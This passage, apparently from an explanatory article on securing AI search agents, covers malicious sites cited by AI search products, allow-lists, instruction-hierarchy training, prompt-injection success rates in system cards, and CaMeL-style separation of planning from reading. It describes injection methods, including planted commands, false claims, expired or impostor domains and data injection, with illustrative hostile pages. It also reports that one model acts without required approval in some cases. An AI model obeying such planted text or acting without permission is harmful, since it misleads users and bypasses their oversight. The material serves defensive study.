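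Overall, 47% of the responses included a malicious address, and 34% cited one in the answer. When given keywords, Grok cited a malicious site without a warning in 41 of 100 answers. ChatGPT Search retrieved about three malicious addresses per query but cited 13.2% of them in its text, compared with 70.7% for Perplexity. Natural questions were safer than keywords on most products. With ChatGPT Search, they raised the number of responses with no malicious address from 39 to 60 out of 100.

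These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers built the queries from the malicious sites' titles and headings. The rates are more relevant to someone looking for a cryptocurrency wallet or a software download, which such sites often imitate.

In a further test with 40 queries, Google and Bing returned malicious addresses more often than any of the AI products did. But the comparison favours the AI products, because the researchers had already reported the malicious addresses from their study to the AI companies, which had started to deal with them.

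### Screening addresses and pages

Luo and colleagues propose a defence that checks an answer after the search product has written it. GPT-4.1 first looks for signs of phishing, malware, scams, spam, fake news and illegal content, and adds warnings or safer alternatives. A detector then examines each cited URL, and GPT-4.1 combines the results into a revised answer.

The researchers compared three detectors. PhishLLM infers which brand a page claims to represent and whether the page tries to collect passwords. The XGBoost detector, named after a standard machine-learning method, works much like a reputation score, using 15 features that include the domain's age, the time left on its registration, the length of the address and whether the domain contains a hyphen. HtmlLLM uses GPT-4.1 to judge from the address and the page's code whether the page is malicious.

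The detectors were tested on 204 cited addresses, and the whole defence was tested on 46 answers that had cited a malicious site without a warning. The first row of the table shows the result for GPT-4.1 with only written instructions and no detector.

| Detector | Malicious addresses caught | Honest addresses flagged | Answers given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17 of 46 |
| PhishLLM | 2 of 83 | 7 of 121 | 12 of 46 |
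| XGBoost | 83 of 83 | 83 of 121 | 46 of 46 |
| HtmlLLM | 67 of 83 | 13 of 121 | 36 of 46 |

XGBoost flagged every malicious address, but also 69% of the legitimate ones. It could easily flag a small company like DogwoodPass, since a new business usually has a new domain. HtmlLLM was much more selective, and with this detector the defence added a warning to 78.3% of the risky answers.

According to the paper's abstract, restricting sites loses about 10.7% of the available information. That figure is HtmlLLM's false positive rate, 13 out of 121, which counts all honest addresses equally, although losing the only page with the answer matters more than losing one of five similar pages. The benefit is also smaller than it may sound, because an answer that gained a warning counted as a success even if it still contained the malicious link.

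HtmlLLM reads the page as well as the address, but it wasn't designed to check ordinary product claims. Its instructions focus on fake brands, unsafe downloads and deceptive spam, so CedarPass's calm article on its own website would probably pass. They also tell GPT-4.1 not to flag popular forums or wikis unless the page itself is clearly malicious. This prevents many false alarms, but a single false recommendation in a Reddit thread would probably pass too.

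### Strangers' text on trusted sites

A list of allowed domains works best when one organisation controls everything on each site, but many sites publish material from others. ClinicalTrials.gov is on OpenAI's example list, but the companies, hospitals and researchers running the trials write their own entries. An entry for a supplement trial could therefore contain the manufacturer's description of its own product.

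Cloud hosting is a more extreme case. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* warns against allowing all of amazonaws.com, because any Amazon cloud customer can put files there. (This PromptArmor is a security company, not the detector of the same name.) The company is mainly worried about agents sending stolen data to an attacker's address, but the same entry would let an agent read an attacker's page. Anthropic's tool rejects wildcards in domain names, but an entry for the parent domain still covers all its subdomains.

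Attackers can also break into a trusted site and add a page. Luo and colleagues excluded such pages from their data when the main site was harmless, because the main site's keywords wouldn't match what the attacker was offering. They also excluded links to cloud storage. These exclusions made the experiment cleaner, but left out the attacks that a list of domains is least able to stop.

Domains also change owners. The test domains from this study were due to expire shortly after 4 January 2026, and Luo and colleagues now warn that they no longer control them. Anyone can buy an expired domain, and if it is still on a developer's list, the agent will treat the new owner's pages like the old owner's. Developers therefore need to check who owns the listed sites, not just whether the sites still work.

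Site owners sometimes let other companies publish on their sites. A newspaper, for example, might rent a section of its website to a marketing company, which publishes coupons or product rankings there. The pages then rank higher in search than they would on the marketing company's own domain. In March 2024, Google added this practice to its spam policies as "site reputation abuse". One of its examples is a medical site that hosts another company's page about the best casinos. That November, Google clarified that the practice breaks the rules even if the site's owner helps produce the pages.

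Google's policy allows some outside contributions, such as syndicated news and posts in ordinary forums or comment sections. The policy can reduce the number of rented pages in Google's results, but an agent that uses another search engine may not benefit.

Listing paths in the allow-list could exclude a rented section of a site. But with Anthropic's tool, a developer can't allow a whole newspaper and block its coupon section in the same request, so the list must name each acceptable section. Entries with paths also don't work for fetching, so the agent couldn't fetch the articles it had found.

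A longer list of permitted sites includes more useful pages but also gives attackers more places to publish. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of carrying a planted page on a given subject, independently of the others. The chance that at least one site carries such a page is then about 5% for a list of five sites (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 63% for a list of 100. The agent might not retrieve the page, but a list of 100 well-known sites is still less safe than any one of them.

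### What a short list leaves out

If the studio's manager allowed only five large technology magazines, the agent couldn't read any of the four password-manager pages. This would stop AlderPass's command and CedarPass's false claim from reaching the agent directly, but a magazine could still repeat CedarPass's claim from a press release. The agent would also miss DogwoodPass's genuine audit report and the makers' current prices.

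Restricting an agent to approved sites most affects searches on new and local subjects. The best source on a fault in a new program may be one user's blog, and a good restaurant may have nothing online except its own site and a few customer reviews. When no permitted page matches a search, Anthropic's tool returns an empty list rather than an error. The model may then answer from its training unless the developer has told it to say that it found nothing.

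No 2026 evaluation seems to have measured how an allow-list changes the quality of answers. In the closest test, blocking user-generated platforms barely changed an automatic quality score, but the agent could still read the rest of the web. A better test would include questions whose best answers are known to be on small sites. Reviewers could then count how often the agent answered wrongly, admitted it had no answer, or found an equally good source on the list.

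The publishers on a list gain readers and influence that their competitors lose. They may also gain income, because product makers have more reason to pay for a review or a rented section on one of the few sites that agents read. Attackers have the same incentive to target those sites. A large company can afford to advertise on them or hire people to deal with their journalists, while DogwoodPass may have only its own website. If many developers copied the same example list, these effects would extend well beyond one agent.

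### Questions that suit a list

An allow-list is most useful when a known organisation has the authority to answer the question and controls the page with the answer.

| Question | Suitable list | Is it adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the approved dose of this drug? | The regulator's site and its database of drug labels | Yes, for that regulator's country |
| How does this function in a software library work? | The library's official documentation | Usually, if the library is genuine |
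| What does this password manager cost? | The maker's site | Usually, for the advertised price |
| Did CedarPass pass its audit? | The auditor's site | Only if the auditor publishes its results |
| Which password manager should the studio buy? | None that is complete | No |
| Where is the best Mexican food near Austin? | None that is complete | No |

OpenAI's example for the drug question includes the US regulator but not the European Medicines Agency, so a patient in France might get advice based on the wrong label.

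For mixed questions, the agent could use a different list at each stage. It could search the open web for possible password managers, then read only each maker's site for prices and the auditors' sites for audit results. The final choice would still depend on judgement, but the agent would have checked some of the facts with the organisations responsible for them.

Restricting an agent to approved sites works only if it has the right address for each organisation. A list with the real DeBank site would exclude its imitation, but an agent that chose the address from search results could pick the imitation. Luo and colleagues tested a similar situation by publishing two websites about an invented subject. They published the second about three weeks after the first, presented it as the official site and used it to tell readers not to trust the original.

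When asked about the subject on Perplexity, all eight models tested treated the later site as authentic and warned against the original, and six used only the later site's content. The models are now old, and because the subject was invented, they had no other sources to consult. But if asked to choose an allow-list, any of them would probably have included the impostor and left out the original. A developer should therefore get a site's address from a source that the site's owner can't edit, such as a regulator's register of licensed companies.

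## Ranking instructions and limiting what the agent can do

A list of approved sites still lets through whatever those sites publish, so some hostile pages will reach the model. A developer can train the model to give web pages less authority than the user. They can also restrict what the agent can do, so that a hostile page causes little damage even if it misleads the model.

### Levels of authority

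In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that attackers could hijack models partly because the models gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. The researchers proposed ranking the sources by authority. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, and then text from tools, including search results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones. It should ignore one that conflicts with them, or refuse to continue if it can't ignore it.

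"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) compares ranking instructions by their source to the way an operating system reserves its most powerful functions for trusted code. But an operating system enforces that limit, while a model only learns to behave as if the limit existed.

To teach the model when to follow a lower-level instruction, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish. They split each request across different levels and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level text.

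An attacking model generated the examples for web pages by inserting instructions into search results, and it earned a reward whenever it misled the target model. One of these instructions was a polite request to include a link to a particular website. The target model then learned to give the answer it would have given without the inserted instruction.

For this training, Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction on a web page conflicts with what the user wants. They describe ideal behaviour less strictly, and their example of an instruction worth following is a link that invites the reader to click for a basketball score. An agent that obeyed the strict rule would ignore an instruction on a price page to look elsewhere for team discounts. The researchers list the strict assumption as something to refine.

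They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had only the general training. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63% in the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the hierarchy in the system message was much less effective than training. The trained model followed harmless lower-level instructions almost as often as before in most tests, but it did worse on two sets they had designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

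### OpenAI's later training set

Researchers have since looked for training examples that a program can grade. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) took ordinary instructions with checkable results, gave them higher priority, and paired each with a conflicting lower-priority instruction. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) criticise that approach because its attacks are fixed and its tasks can encourage a model to refuse too much.

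Guo and colleagues also work at OpenAI, which now separates its own rules (system) from those of the company building a product (developer). The full order is system, developer, user, tool. They define the hierarchy by starting with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and going through the roles from the top. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that would satisfy role i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

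The symbol ∩ means the responses in both sets. A lower-level instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-level one.

This rule is less protective than it looks. Suppose the developer requires answers in English, the studio's manager asks which password manager to buy, and AlderPass's page contains a command to recommend AlderPass and leave out its competitors. An English answer that recommends only AlderPass satisfies all three, so the rule, read literally, allows the command. The rule blocks it only if the model infers that the manager wanted a fair comparison, which people rarely state. Wallace and colleagues' stricter assumption would block the command either way.

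Each task in IH-Challenge has a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed it. An attacker model with no safeguards writes a lower-priority message meant to make the target model break the instruction. It tries the message on the current version of the target and revises it based on the result. The target then earns a reward for each response that passes the check. Because the attacker always works against the latest version, its messages get harder to resist as the target improves.

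Some tasks only look like attacks. For example, the model might have a password that isn't confidential, and refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the average score for resisting attacks rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Training GPT-5-Mini on the full set raised its score on OpenAI's fixed collection of injections against agents from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00. Its score on CyberSecEval 2, a public test, rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The model also did slightly worse in ordinary chats, where a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training.

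The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks from IH-Challenge, with a shared bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The attackers could see each response and try again. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when a copy of the trained model also checked its responses for violations. The tasks differed from those in the fixed collection, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a perfect score on one test didn't make the model immune. Attacks adapted to a defence often succeed at higher rates than those in fixed test sets.

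A newer proposal, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranks instructions in five levels and bases the training penalty on how serious a violation is. Breaking a platform's safety rule counts as more serious than breaking a rule near the bottom. Five levels create ten pairs that can conflict, and the paper argues that earlier work hadn't tested every pair.

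### Obedience and belief

The hierarchy works best on AlderPass's page, which contains a command from the level with the least authority. A model that recognises this can ignore the command however the owner words it.

Ranking instructions helps only some of the time in the BirchPass case. If the model treats the demand to register the studio's details as an instruction from a web page, it should stop or ask the manager. But the model could also read the demand as a fact about how BirchPass sells its product. Registering would then look like a step in carrying out the manager's request for prices.

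An instruction hierarchy doesn't stop CedarPass's false audit claim, because the claim contains no command. The model can still treat the claim as evidence, even though the page has no authority to give orders. This limit matters because false claims succeeded far more often than hidden commands in Chen and colleagues' SearchGEO test. Training a model to disregard everything on web pages would protect it from CedarPass, but would also make search useless to it. The hierarchy rightly doesn't block DogwoodPass's page, which is true and also contains no command.

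*Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring these failures separately. A successful command is an instruction hijack, and a successful false claim is evidence poisoning. Ranking manipulation changes which products or sources an answer favours, against the user's stated criteria, while leaving the facts unchanged. To show that a command caused a bad answer, researchers would run the page and a copy with the same facts but no command many times each, then compare the results.

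### Injection results in system cards

Most major AI models come with a system card, in which the company describes how it tested the model. These cards now often include attack success rates for prompt injection, but companies count different things.

Anthropic has published the most detail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that used very strong attacks. Against Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rates for competing models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%.

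Those three rates also show that some of the test's scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in about 38% of cases (1 − 0.953¹⁰), which is close to the measured rate. At least one of a hundred attempts would succeed in more than 99% of cases, far above the measured 63%. An attack that has already failed many times is therefore less likely to succeed on the next attempt than the single-attempt rate implies.

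The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.5, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% on similar ones.

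A browser test's result also depends on whether it covers the model alone or the whole product. When Anthropic released its Claude browser extension more widely, it used an internal attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. It reported separate results for each model alone, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones. A company can lower the product's attack success rate by improving the safeguards without changing the model.

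Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. But in Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, which ran without the extra safeguards in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Resisting a web page's instructions therefore seems to be a separate skill from refusing a harmful task.

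OpenAI reports separate rates for direct injection, by the user, and indirect injection, through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an August 2026 update to the system card for GPT-5.6, which has three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. About 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model trained to find them. Indirect attacks succeeded at an average rate of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

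The indirect rate is the relevant one for search agents, and Sol's is about 75 times its direct rate. TechRepublic cautions that these rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a working product. If the 3.77% indirect rate did hold in working products, a hostile page that reached 1,000 agents would hijack about 38 of them.

The choice of test makes a similar difference. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Sol scored 1.000 on known attacks delivered through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, but 0.910 on a harder test involving search and function calls.

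| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% of attacks succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | None succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by GPT-Red | About 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks through tools | 3.77% succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Known attacks through connectors | Score of 1.000 |
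| GPT-5.6 Sol | Search and function calls | Score of 0.910 |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and the browser), while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 in one setting. Google is missing from the table because VentureBeat, comparing the companies' documents from spring 2026, found that Google had published no injection result for its Gemini 3 models.

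Both companies have also released newer models, including those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and, later in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Even much better results on the same tests would be weak evidence about CedarPass, because OpenAI's definition of an indirect attack requires malicious instructions and the CedarPass article has none.

### Separating the reader from the actor

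A different approach is to assume that a page will sometimes fool the model and to limit the consequences. The simplest limit is to withhold a capability. An agent that can't make payments can't buy a fake licence key. Withholding capabilities also helps when a model exceeds its permissions without any attacker. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access.

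Most useful agents need some access, though. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which lets an agent read web pages and take actions but keeps the two jobs separate. Suppose the studio's manager asks the agent to find the team prices of AlderPass and BirchPass and buy twelve licences for the cheaper one.

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and none of the web pages. It writes a short program that fetches both price pages, extracts the prices, compares them and pays.
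2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract a price, it gives the page to a second model, which has no tools and can return only the kind of value the program asked for, here a number.
3. The software labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it. Anything calculated from a value inherits its label, so a total based on BirchPass's price still counts as coming from BirchPass's page.
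4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules that the developer has written. One rule might forbid sending staff details to a site that the manager hasn't approved. Another might require approval for any payment that depends on a number from the web.

AlderPass's command could still mislead the second model. But that model can't pay anyone, run a search or skip BirchPass's page, and the planning model never receives the command. The first two steps therefore protect the plan however convincing the hostile text is, which training can't guarantee.

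The protection doesn't cover the values the second model returns. AlderPass could get that model to return a price of one cent, and the program would compare the prices correctly but rank AlderPass as cheaper based on the false price. Qian and colleagues call this data injection. The labels help here because the payment rule would make the software show the manager the amount before paying.

BirchPass's registration requirement would fail for a different reason. The planning model wrote the program before anyone had read the page, so the program has no registration step and would stop when it found no price. The studio would keep its staff details private, but the manager wouldn't get the comparison.

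### What the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues measured this kind of loss with AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email and online banking. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without CaMeL.

An unprotected agent also completes fewer tasks when someone attacks it. In AgentDojo results that Qian and colleagues cite, GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.0% under attack, and it carried out the attacker's goal in 57.7% of 629 cases. These figures come from an older model in a different experiment, so they only suggest the scale. If attacks were that frequent, a defence would be worth using even if it reduced task completion by seven percentage points.

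CaMeL probably hinders open-ended research more than AgentDojo's office tasks, which mostly have a clearer end point. A deep-research tool chooses its next search after reading the results of the last one, whereas CaMeL's planning model has to decide as much as possible beforehand. It could write a program that loops over whatever product names a search returns, but it would have more trouble planning for a page that reveals an unexpected security breach and requires a new line of inquiry.

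Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to strict isolation for a related reason. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The assistant should act on the approval if it is real, but an assistant that can't let an email influence its actions will ignore both real and false approvals. They prefer systems that work out the context and check it. One design they mention uses firewalls to convert each incoming message into a form defined by the task. They regard such systems as early steps.

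Developers can also use a much simpler version of the separation by letting a page supply only certain kinds of data. Qian and colleagues tested this with llms.txt, a file that a website's owner writes to summarise the site for AI systems and list useful links. They gave a model 24 tasks and kept the ordinary evidence the same. When the model received the full text of a malicious file, it gave the attacker's answer in at least 21 tasks. When it received only the file's links, it gave no answer known to be the attacker's, although one was unclear.

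That difference is encouragingly large for a defence that doesn't have to judge the text. But the test was small, and the model didn't follow the links to live pages, where the attacker could have repeated the same claim. Withholding those pages too would be harder, because an agent needs them more than it needs a site's summary of itself.

### Asking before acting

Wallace and colleagues suggested asking users to approve certain actions as a safeguard alongside training. Qian and colleagues recommend the same for actions with serious consequences, combined with rules about what each task permits. For a search agent, such actions would include making payments, installing software and submitting personal details.

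A developer can train the model to ask for the user's approval, or have the payment tool refuse to run without it. The tool's check doesn't depend on the model asking, which even a trained model may not always do. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026), which marks its figures as unverified, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial actions, 0.99 for other high-risk actions and 0.93 for general ones. If each score is the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have, the model acted without permission in 7% of the general cases.

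The wording of the request matters too. If the agent explains that BirchPass needs the studio's details to prepare a quote, it is repeating BirchPass's false reason, and the manager may well agree. A safer request would come from the software and include only facts it can verify, such as the site's address and the exact information about to be sent. The manager could then ask why the site needs a name to provide a price list.

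People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 1,000 is malicious, the person approving them would see a malicious one about every 50 days, after approving roughly 1,000 others. It makes more sense for the agent to ask rarely and to take easily reversible actions without approval.

With the fake Python library that Zscaler found, even an accurate approval request might not have prevented the payment. A developer whose installation had just failed could still have approved paying for the licence key, because they believed the false claim that it was necessary.

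### The answer itself

CaMeL does not prevent false claims in an answer. If the manager asks whether CedarPass has passed a security audit, the planning model writes a sensible program, the second model reads CedarPass's article and returns "yes", and the software passes this on to the manager, all without breaking a rule. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude attacks that change only the text a user receives, such as a misleading summary of an email.

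The labels could still be useful. They identify CedarPass's own site as the source of the "yes", so the software could show that beside the answer. A developer could also write a rule that holds back a claim, like an action, until a source outside the seller's control confirms it. Qian and colleagues recommend independent corroboration for high-stakes claims, but there may be no such source for CedarPass's audit.

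Many search agents only produce an answer, and the person reading it acts on it. The agent in this example might have no payment tool, no access to email and a rule against filling in forms. It could still tell the manager that CedarPass had passed its audit, and the manager would then move all the studio's passwords to CedarPass.
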